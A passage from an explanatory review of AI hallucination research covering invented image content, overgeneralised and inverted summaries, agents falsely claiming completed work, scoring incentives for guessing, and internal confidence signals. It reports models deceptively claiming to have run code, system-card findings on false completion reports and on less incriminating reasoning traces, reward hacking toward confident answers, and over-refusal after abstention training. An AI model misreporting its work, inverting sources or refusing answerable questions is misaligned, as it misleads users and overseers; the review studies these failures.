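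Even a model that read every image perfectly could produce a mirage, inventing an image when none was provided, because training never covered that case. This gap in the training data is probably a more important cause of mirages than ignoring images, and the experiments support this.

### Training models to notice

The remedy has two stages. The first trains the model to match each question with its correct image rather than with wrong ones. The second pairs each question in turn with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray) and an unrelated one. The model learns to answer when the image is correct and to decline otherwise.

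Ahmed and colleagues tried this on ten openly available models, some more than once, for a total of 15 training runs. They tested each model on 1,000 new questions, again with four images each. The models produced mirages for 45.0 to 88.2 per cent of the blank or wrong images before training, and for 2.9 to 18.1 per cent afterwards. These rates are not comparable with those from Phantom-0, because they include wrong images and "blank" here means a black picture rather than no picture.

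The average results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which the researchers trained four times, show where the remaining problem lies:

| Image | Failure counted | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Unrelated | Mirage | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Wrong, but of the same kind | Mirage | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Correct | Refusal to answer | 2.6 | 14.8 |

The method almost eliminated mirages for blank images, but it was much less effective when the wrong image resembled the right one. Similar images are also the more dangerous case, for example when a model is given a chest X-ray from the wrong patient.

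The training also made models refuse questions they could have answered. Across the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate of false refusals on correct images ranged from 3.5 to 25.0 per cent, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most refusals. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, refused 44.3 per cent of the time. The runs of each model differed only in their random seed, so a developer can't be sure in advance how often a trained model will wrongly refuse. However, the researchers found that they could adjust the balance between mirages and refusals after training.

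Instructing Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain when the image didn't support the question also cut mirages, to 7.0 per cent, but the model then refused 38.0 per cent of valid questions.

Further experiments on the same model suggest that the second stage accounts for most of the reduction in mirages. Training on correct images alone raised the mirage rate from 44.7 to 96.4 per cent. Adding blank images to the training stopped mirages for blank images, but the rate for wrong images stayed at 91.6 per cent. Training on all four kinds of image, without the first stage, lowered the overall rate to 6.1 per cent. The first stage on its own did not reduce mirages.

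These models are small. The automated judge also tended to count more responses as mirages than human annotators did, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training. The improvement is still far too large for the judge's errors to explain, and it carried over to a separate set of questions, where mirages fell from 38.0 to 5.2 per cent.

### Questions with false premises

A question about a missing image has the false premise that an image is present. Text questions can have false premises too, such as those in HalluHard's shorter test about invented artworks and papers. Models declined to answer these more often than questions about real but obscure items. So models from 2025 could reject some false premises, even though they accepted nearly any suggestion that an image was present.

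Training a model to reject one kind of false premise can make it worse at rejecting another. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in one test on unanswerable questions that always came with a genuine image. In another, they used an existing dataset that teaches models to reject false claims about what a genuine image contains, such as a mention of an object that isn't there. The mirage rate was 44.7 per cent before training, and rose to 77.3 and 73.9 per cent respectively.

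The skill evidently did not transfer. A model can learn to recognize that a picture contains no dog without learning to check whether it received a picture at all. Training on one kind of missing information may therefore not help a model handle another kind, and may even make it worse at doing so if every example teaches it to assume that the rest of the input is complete.

### Summaries that claim too much

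When a scientific paper lacks what the task needs, it usually lacks evidence for a general conclusion. A reader wants to know whether a drug works, but the paper reports only what happened to certain patients over a certain period. A model fills that gap with an unsupported generalization when it changes a trial's finding that "the drug reduced headaches" to "the drug reduces headaches."

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals. They then checked the conclusions of each summary and each original for three kinds of broad statement:

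- a claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", with no indication of how many people it applies to
- a result in the present tense, where the past tense would limit it to the people in the study
- a recommendation, where the study only described a finding

One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two specific doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and made a general claim about safety.

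Medical experts had also summarised the full articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. Their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but the models' summaries were. Compared with the experts' summaries, the models' had an odds ratio of 4.85 for broader claims (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

An odds ratio compares odds, not percentages. If 40 per cent of the experts' summaries contained a broad statement, the odds would be 40 to 60, and multiplying them by 4.85 would give a rate of about 76 per cent for the models. The difference is large, but the abstract's phrase "nearly five times more likely" exaggerates it. The comparison involved only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

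Asking for accuracy usually backfired. Peters and Chin-Yee gave some models a prompt that told them not to introduce inaccuracies. These were the percentages of summaries with broad statements for 100 medical abstracts, of which only 20 per cent contained such statements in the original:

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
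| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The researchers compare this to people trying not to think of a pink elephant, but did not test that explanation. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, did help. At a temperature of zero, the odds of a broad statement were 76 per cent lower than at a typical setting.

Summaries by the three Claude models were not significantly broader than the originals, but this may partly reflect the small sample. With a simple request, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate on the medical abstracts was 40 per cent, twice that of the originals.

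The study classified summaries by their wording, regardless of whether a broader claim was justified. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counted as overgeneralising, even though many readers would hardly notice the change and many scientists write that way. The dulaglutide summary is a much more serious case. All ten models are out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

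### Changing what a document says

A model can also replace something the document does contain. To study this, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents for *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. The documents in each pair differ only in their central claim, which agrees with what models have learned in one version and contradicts it in the other. Both versions present the claim as the conclusion of a large study. The model has to summarise the document, and a faithful summary should report the claim in either version. The model may add that the claim is false, as long as it keeps that comment separate.

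The researchers tested 22 model versions from eight families and measured how much less often each one reported a claim faithfully when the claim contradicted its training. With a simple request for a summary, the gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was close to zero on political, moral and unsettled scientific questions, where the model had no firm answer to substitute.

The worst failures were silent inversions, in which the summary reports the opposite of what the document says. A person who asked for a summary of a false health claim, perhaps to rebut it, would think the document was correct.

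Larger models often had larger gaps, and so did models at later stages of post-training. The change across stages is clearest in Tulu 3, an open model whose developers have released its intermediate versions. After training on example answers, the 70-billion-parameter version faithfully summarised 90.9 per cent of the contradicting documents on safety-related topics and inverted 6.2 per cent. After further training on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, it summarised only 36.3 per cent faithfully and inverted 46.9 per cent.

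Zahraei and colleagues think this happens because models learn from the preferred answers in training not to repeat harmful claims, and then avoid repeating them even when the task is only to report what a document says. To test this, they changed a smaller model's training pairs so that the preferred answers were faithful summaries, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This is good evidence that the choice of preferred answers matters, although about half the gap remained.

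Some failures in the study were visible to the user rather than silent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but its main failure on safety-related topics was refusing to write the summary, which it did for 46.6 per cent of the documents. It inverted only 1.3 per cent.

Inversions also seem to depend on the documents being artificial. Seven models given 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation produced only two inversions in 4,592 responses. The models still altered many of the posts, usually by softening "this cures cancer" into something like "the author claims that this cures cancer". Some readers would consider that good practice, so the share of summaries counted as unfaithful, 37 to 46 per cent with a simple request, is open to dispute.

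An explicit instruction to be faithful helped most models a little but made five of fifteen worse. One of the five, Gemma 3 12B, had often reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction prohibited adding any opinion or judgement, so the model dropped the disclaimer, and its faithfulness on socially sensitive topics fell by 26 points.

### Reports of work that never happened

Many models now work as agents that run searches, edit files and execute code before reporting back. An agent that lacks a tool or can't finish a task is in much the same position as a model asked about a missing image. It can disclose the problem or write the report that would normally follow a completed task.

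Models sometimes claim to have completed tasks that are beyond their abilities. Halstead and Westover document this in o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes a reasoning trace. They asked it for the result of a piece of code and insisted that it carry out every step exactly as written. Without a reasoning trace, it is hard to tell whether a false claim of completion is a hallucination, an attempt to please the user or deliberate deception. Halstead and Westover argue that o3-mini's trace often reveals deception.

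The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the model writes in its trace that it skipped the steps, then writes in its answer that it carried them out, it already had the information needed for an honest report, so better knowledge would not help. But a trace without such an admission does not prove that the false report was an innocent mistake.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more recent results from two tests. The first checks the model's final message on coding tasks for false statements, including claims to have completed an action, checked the result or started work in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, made such statements four times as often as Astra. In the second, the model gets a task that needs a web search, but the search tool isn't available. Sol's final message failed to mention this problem ten times as often as Astra's.

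This is an improvement if researchers outside OpenAI can reproduce it, but we can't tell from ratios how common the failures are. A fourfold reduction could be from 40 per cent to 10, or from 4 to 1. OpenAI also chose the coding tasks to provoke false reports and left out the instructions it normally uses in its products to discourage them, so even the underlying rates would not apply to ordinary use.

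The same document reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning trace. So as false reports become rarer, reading the trace for signs of deception, as Halstead and Westover did, may also become less reliable.

### The typical answer

In most of these cases, the model fills the gap with whatever usually goes there. A question about a mole is usually about a suspicious one, and a conclusion about a drug usually says whether the drug works. Inverted summaries also fit this pattern, since they restore the claim that is more common in the training text. False reports from agents probably fit too, because the final message of a coding task usually says that the task is done, though nobody has shown that this is the cause. Over-inference about a user's traits looks like another instance.

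When the input lacks what the task needs, a typical answer is often correct and reads like any other. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions in reasoning traces that models wrote with and without an image. They suggest running the same question both ways. If removing the image doesn't change the answers, they did not depend on it. Zahraei and colleagues apply the same idea to text, using paired documents. Someone with only one answer cannot make this comparison.

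## Why does training favour a guess over "I don't know"?

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a model that lacks a fact often guesses instead of saying so. First, pretraining produces a base model that makes up facts it hasn't seen, even if every sentence in the training data is true. Second, developers judge their models by tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so they have little incentive to train models to stop guessing. The article, published in *Nature* in April 2026, revises the September 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

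The first reason rests on a theorem that covers only base models, which few people use directly. The second reason applies to the assistants people use, but it is an argument about incentives and is harder to test.

### Is it valid?

Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with a task they call "Is-It-Valid", which is to decide whether a given text is valid or an error. Half the examples in the "Is-It-Valid" task come from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors. The other half are errors drawn at random from all the plausible ones, such as a real person's name with the wrong birthday.

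Any language model can perform the second task, because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above a cut-off, the text counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. Kalai and colleagues set the cut-off at 1 divided by the number of plausible errors. They then prove that a model that does badly at this task must also generate errors:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

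- err is the share of the model's own output that is erroneous.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the model misclassifies.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts among all the plausible ones.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cut-off and the share of the training distribution that those texts make up.

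The proof considers two kinds of misclassification. In the first, the model accepts an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the examples, but the model generates each accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as high. In the second, the model rejects valid texts. Suppose the rejected valid texts make up 30 per cent of the training distribution. If the model is calibrated, about 30 per cent of its output is also below the cut-off. Nearly all of that output must be errors, because each valid text below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E| and there are far fewer valid texts than errors.

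A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, so it is a good check on the formula. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, works through this case. Suppose "I don't know" makes up 5 per cent of the training distribution. The model rejects every other valid text, so 2·err_iiv is 0.95. But it gives "I don't know" a probability of 1 instead of 0.05, so δ is also 0.95. The two terms cancel, and the formula no longer requires any errors, but only because the model is extremely badly calibrated.

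### Birthdays that appear once

Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that are easy to learn. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so if the training data does not give someone's birthday, a model cannot tell the true date from the other 364.

For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler result, that the error rate should be at least about the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 200 of the 1,000 birthday statements in the data are about people whose birthday is stated only once, the base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

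Most of the errors are about people whose birthdays never appear in the training data. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many such people there are from the facts that appear exactly once. If 20 per cent of a sample is things that appeared once, about 20 per cent of further draws from the same source will be things that have not appeared before. A calibrated model states birthdays for these unseen people about as often as the source does, but it can only guess the dates, so it is wrong 364 times out of 365.

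The word "about" covers some corrections, which are large for small datasets. The full formula subtracts 2/364 (about half a percentage point), (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, and δ. If δ is zero and 20 per cent of examples are one-offs, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18 per cent with 100 million examples and less than 8 per cent with one million.

The result explains why models rarely get capital cities wrong, since those appear many times. It explains invented references less well. Authors and publishers mention most publications many times, so few should appear only once, yet models became notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues accept this and suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

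Their general bound allows for such causes, because a model can also fail at Is-It-Valid when it represents the problem badly. DeepSeek-V3, for example, miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because it processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. Kalai and colleagues found that a related model, DeepSeek-R1, counts letters reliably by spelling the word out in its reasoning trace. The single-occurrence result is therefore a minimum for one cause of error, and other causes can raise the error rate.

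### The assumption of calibration

The theorem unrealistically assumes that the training data contains no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that prompts in training come from the same distribution as those in use. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make more errors where these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that the model is calibrated, and a model that isn't may make fewer errors than the simple rule suggests.

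They argue that pretraining makes δ small. Pretraining minimises the loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. If the texts above the cut-off have too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up will lower the loss. δ equals the steepness of the loss with respect to that scaling, so training should bring δ close to zero in any model flexible enough to make the adjustment. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 are some evidence for this. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning then made it less so.

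Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often facts appear. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 sampled facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

The direction fits the theory, but the rate is only about half what the simple rule implies. The bound still holds, because the models' calibration also got worse as one-off facts became more common. Predicting a real model's error rate from the share of one-off facts therefore requires measuring its calibration too.

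Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating a small part of the training data, in some cases only 5 per cent. This cut hallucinations by up to 40 per cent without reducing accuracy, which is good evidence that calibration and hallucination are linked as the theory predicts. However, Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original version of the theorem, reviewed the paper for the journal, so an independent replication would be useful.

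### How tests reward guessing

Post-training doesn't have to preserve calibration, so it could remove these errors. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute its persistence to how most tests score answers.

The usual test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right will score higher on average by guessing. If a model guesses on 1,000 questions with a 10 per cent chance of being right on each, it will score about 100 points and make about 900 false statements. If it answers "I don't know" to all of them, it will make no false statements but score 0.

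Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some problems, which may include hallucinations. So WildBench may also score a made-up answer higher than "I don't know".

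A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's probability of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c)L

This is above zero only when c is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the test should therefore set the penalty at

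L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2.) At 80 per cent confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70 per cent, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. The net score in AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50 per cent.

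Kalai and colleagues show how much the scoring rule matters using two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three columns below give their percentages, and the last two apply the formula to them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
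| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. With either penalty, GPT-5-mini scores far higher, but both models score below zero, so a model that never answered would beat them both. The results were similar in OpenAI's first published comparison, where a model it called gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent of answers right and 26 per cent wrong, against 24 and 75 per cent for o4-mini.

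When the researchers told GPT-5-mini always to guess, it answered almost every question and got 21.8 per cent right. It attempted about 62 more questions in every hundred than before, but got only about 6 more right. Fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were correct, so its earlier refusals were mostly sensible.

### Stating the penalty in the question

In an exam, students usually know whether wrong answers lose marks. Kalai and colleagues propose giving models the same information through an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question, for instance that abstaining earns 75 per cent of the credit. A reliable model can then guess when a wrong answer scores no worse than abstaining, and abstain when it scores much worse. They also want developers to use such rules in the main tests, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards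 guessing.

To see what the rules would encourage, they tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four models from late 2025 or earlier. Each model answers every SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell below gives the score per 100 questions without this check and then with it. The net scores use a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
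|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. But it raised every net score, whether or not the question stated the rule, so the penalty alone is enough to reward caution. Stating the rule also helped, because the models adjusted to it. Without the check, Grok 4's net score rose from 2 to 22 once the question gave the rule.

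The article also reports that the check helped when the model was told there was no penalty. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because abstaining is pointless without a penalty and the researchers switched to a different method, in which the model picks the better of its two answers.

All four models were still overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero without the check, so it would have done better by never answering.

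### Do models follow the stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues found that the four models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. The models may have compared their confidence with the threshold, or the wording may have made them more cautious in general.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used the same scoring rule in smaller open models to separate the effect of the threshold from that of an explicit option to abstain. With the threshold at 75 per cent, adding one line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

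*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that the wording of a prompt greatly affects how often a model abstains. The researchers told models to abstain from a multiple-choice question, by asking for help, if their confidence was below a given threshold. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5 per cent of the time until the threshold reached 80 per cent. With 13 of 20 paraphrases of that prompt, it abstained more than 80 per cent of the time at a threshold of 100 per cent.

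Larger models don't necessarily respond to penalties either. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with stated penalties of up to 100 points for an error. The models typically abstained on less than 1 per cent of questions and got more than 10 per cent wrong. This seems to conflict with the SimpleQA results, possibly because the questions were different. A model that has just worked through a calculation may be more confident in its answer than one trying to recall an obscure date.

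A high abstention rate on an open-rubric test is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the rule. A better test would vary the threshold, keep the rest of the wording the same, and check which questions the model declines.

### Would different scores change training?

Kalai and colleagues argue that better ways of scoring tests would lead to better models, because developers choose their data, methods and final models largely by test scores. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Developers don't have to wait for the leaderboards to change. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most SimpleQA questions and so had lower accuracy than an older model.

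Training has the same flaw. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model therefore loses nothing by guessing. They changed the reward to 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer, then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult mathematics problems.

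With no penalty, the model got 11.4 per cent of problems wrong. A penalty of 1 reduced this to 6.25 per cent, and the model still got 87.6 per cent right. A penalty of 10 reduced errors to 2.75 per cent, but the model abstained on 34 per cent of problems, including many it could have solved. In another experiment, on logic puzzles, an even smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain every time.

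The reward affects whether a model guesses, at least in small models on problems with a definite answer. It is harder to train one model to adapt to whatever penalty the prompt states. When Mohamadi and colleagues tried this, the model responded in the right direction but only weakly. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on thresholds of 50 and 90 per cent, then tested it at 30 per cent. The model answered 17 per cent of the questions at the 30 per cent threshold and 31 per cent at the 50 per cent threshold, although it should have answered more at the lower one. Training on four thresholds instead of two corrected the order but left some of the other problems.

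None of these experiments shows whether a different leaderboard would lead developers to choose different rewards. Models have improved a lot on AA-Omniscience, a test that penalises errors. The incentive argument predicts this improvement, but models' factual knowledge has also grown, and nobody has shown that the test caused the change.

### Unfamiliar facts and confident answers

Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on example answers, can also encourage guessing. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues studied the effect of fine-tuning a model on facts it did not already know. As Kalai and colleagues summarise the result, hallucinations at first became less common and later more common. One plausible explanation is that an example answer with an unfamiliar fact teaches the model both the fact and the habit of stating details it has no basis for. If so, even an answer that its writer knows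 to be correct can be bad training for the model.

More recent work by Miao and Kearns suggests that repetition also matters. They fine-tuned language models on short biographies and found that the models hallucinated less when fewer of the facts appeared only once. In six of the eight set-ups they tried, repeating a small part of the examples produced a significant further reduction. Many developers routinely remove duplicates from their data, and this result is a reason to reconsider doing so for facts a model needs to learn reliably.

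Human preferences are another likely cause. Post-training often rewards the answers that raters prefer, so if raters prefer confident and complete answers, the assistant will learn to give them. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) cites two supporting studies. Sharma and colleagues found that human preference data sometimes favours agreeable or convincingly written answers over true ones. Nirman and colleagues found that many users preferred a false answer, stated confidently or without a warning, to an admission of ignorance.

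*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the result as "reward hacking", in which models learn to appear confident and fluent because those qualities correlate with high rewards. Using a language model as the judge can make this worse. *I-CALM* (2026), which studies prompts that encourage abstention, cites evidence that training on human feedback can make a model's language more overconfident.

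Moon measured a related change in the probabilities models compute. He compared models from four open families before and after training on preferences. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the models' average confidence and their accuracy grew by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed.

This does not mean preference training is bad for honesty overall. In the same four families, scores that penalise errors improved at that stage. Kalai and colleagues note that training on human feedback has reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. In Moon's study, a single adjustment to the spread of the probabilities removed most of the difference in calibration, so the models still had the information about which answers were more likely to be right.

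### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers' proofs that language models will always hallucinate may well be correct, but each depends on conditions that a real assistant can avoid.

The best-known argument, by Xu and colleagues in 2024, comes from the theory of computation. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises it as showing that no computable model can reproduce every possible computable "ground truth" in all cases. Every model will therefore face some questions it can't answer correctly, but it hallucinates only if it answers them anyway.

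Imamura makes a similar point with yes-or-no questions. Turing proved that no computer program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A system that must answer yes or no to every such question will therefore sometimes be wrong. If it can abstain, it can avoid all errors by never answering, so Imamura asks how many questions it can answer without error.

A program that is never wrong must abstain on some questions that have a definite answer. For any formal theory rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, no program that always replies can say "yes" to every statement the theory can prove and "no" to every statement it can disprove. Most questions people ask are nothing like these, and Imamura cautions that the result concerns the worst case and doesn't predict how often real models hallucinate.

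Some theorists have shown that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) proves only that, under certain conditions, a model will be more confident than its own components justify, though its answer may still be true.

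Kalai and colleagues use a simple example to show that hallucination is not strictly unavoidable. A program could answer questions using a database and a calculator, and output "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be of limited use as an assistant. Their theorem does not apply to this program because it is not calibrated to the distribution of ordinary text.

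The practical difficulty is deciding when to abstain. OpenAI's summary of the work compares a small model that has no knowledge of Māori with one that has a little. The first can safely decline every question in Māori, but the second has to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. This fits HalluHard's finding that models guessed more about obscure papers than about invented ones. A model that can't reliably identify which questions it can answer will either make some errors or refuse many questions it could have answered.

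### Claims that go beyond a given input

The theory is about false statements and only partly covers unwarranted extrapolation. The single-occurrence result doesn't explain why a model would turn "the drug reduced headaches" into "the drug reduces headaches". Everything the model needs for a faithful summary is in the context, so it isn't missing a rare fact.

The general bound is more flexible because Kalai and colleagues let any set of plausible texts count as errors, such as all summaries that go further than their sources. But the theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, and under this definition that would be badly wrong. Maynez and colleagues found that even journalists' summaries often add things the article doesn't support. A model trained on such text learns to extrapolate by imitating it, so we don't need a theorem about rare facts to explain why it does.

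The argument about scoring carries over better to extrapolation. A right-or-wrong test rewards a lucky extrapolation just as it rewards a lucky guess. If every question in a visual test comes with its image, a model gets no credit for being able to notice when one is missing. If models fill in the most likely image, this helps explain why later training doesn't correct the habit. Search doesn't remove the incentive, because a right-or-wrong test still rewards a guess when the search results don't settle the question.

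The remedy applies less well to summaries, because the penalty t/(1 − t) assumes that a model can only answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain. When a summary of a drug trial would overstate the result, a narrower claim, such as one that mentions the forty participants and the four weeks, is more useful than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories leave out hedging, omitting doubtful details and asking the user a question. A scoring rule for summaries would have to measure how far each claim goes beyond the source, which is much harder to automate than checking a birthday.

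## Does a model carry an internal signal that it is guessing?

Rewarding a model for abstaining helps only if the model has an internal signal that separates what it knows from what it is guessing. Several studies have found such signals. A model's activations often differ between facts it can recall and details it makes up, and researchers have made models decline or answer questions by changing those activations. The signals are much weaker when a wrong answer comes from a strong association the model learned in training.

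### Probability, truth and familiarity

Three quantities could indicate a guess, and they are easy to confuse:

- Word probability is how likely the model is to produce a particular piece of text.
- Estimated truth is how likely an answer is to be correct, according to the model's own computations.
- Familiarity is how much training has left in the model about the subject of the question.

A phrasing of a true answer can have a low probability because the answer's probability is split among many phrasings. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Suppose a model gives 45 per cent to "Washington", 35 per cent to "George Washington" and 15 per cent to other ways of naming him. No single phrasing reaches 50 per cent, although together they total 95 per cent. Long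 answers also tend to have lower probabilities than short ones, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1.

False sentences can have high probabilities too. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that 35 base models gave to possible and impossible sentences. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket from "the explorer" or from "the brake". Only the explorer could conceivably issue a ticket, but "brake" often appears near "car". On pairs like this, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and larger models were often worse than smaller ones. The probability of a sentence is therefore a poor measure of whether it could be true. The researchers did not ask the models questions, so the results don't show that the models would say brakes can issue tickets.

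Word probabilities still help somewhat. A model that spreads its probability thinly over many different birthdays is probably guessing. But to find out how likely an answer is to be true, researchers need to separate the answer from its wording.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic first did this with multiple-choice questions. The model only had to answer with a letter, such as "A", "B" or "C", so the probability was no longer split among paraphrases of the same answer. Their largest models were well calibrated in this format, but replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration.

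For open questions they used a measure called P(True). The model writes an answer, then sees the question and answer together and judges whether the answer is true. P(True) is the probability it gives to "true". On trivia, arithmetic, programming and other tasks, P(True) distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and it did so better for larger models. It also worked better when the model first saw several of its other attempts at the question. The probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt included examples of the task, but less so without them.

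P(IK), short for "the probability that I know", is a prediction, made from the question alone, of how likely the model is to answer correctly. The researchers added a small extra output to the model and trained it to make this prediction. If a model gets a question right in 3 out of 10 attempts, the ideal P(IK) is 30 per cent.

A model could predict its own success well by learning which questions are hard for everyone, without any information about its own knowledge. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which is modest evidence of self-knowledge. After training on trivia, P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, also helped to identify which mathematics and programming problems the model could solve, but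 the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

Later results are mixed. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested P(True) in two newer models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It reports AUROC, the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. On trivia, P(True) scored 0.66 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama. The scores were lower on mathematics (0.48 and 0.62) and on WinoBias, a test of common-sense reasoning (0.45 and 0.59).

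This shows that P(True) is unreliable in at least some newer models. It does not overturn the earlier result, because these models have 7 and 8 billion parameters, while the largest in the 2022 study had 52 billion. The 2022 finding about human feedback has held up better. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback looked miscalibrated until the spread of their probabilities was given a simple adjustment, and Moon has since found much the same in newer open models.

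### Known and unknown names

P(True) and P(IK) use a number the model produces, without examining how the model produces it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the signal in the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a few patterns from a very large set. Researchers call these patterns features, and many are active only when the text contains one recognisable kind of thing.

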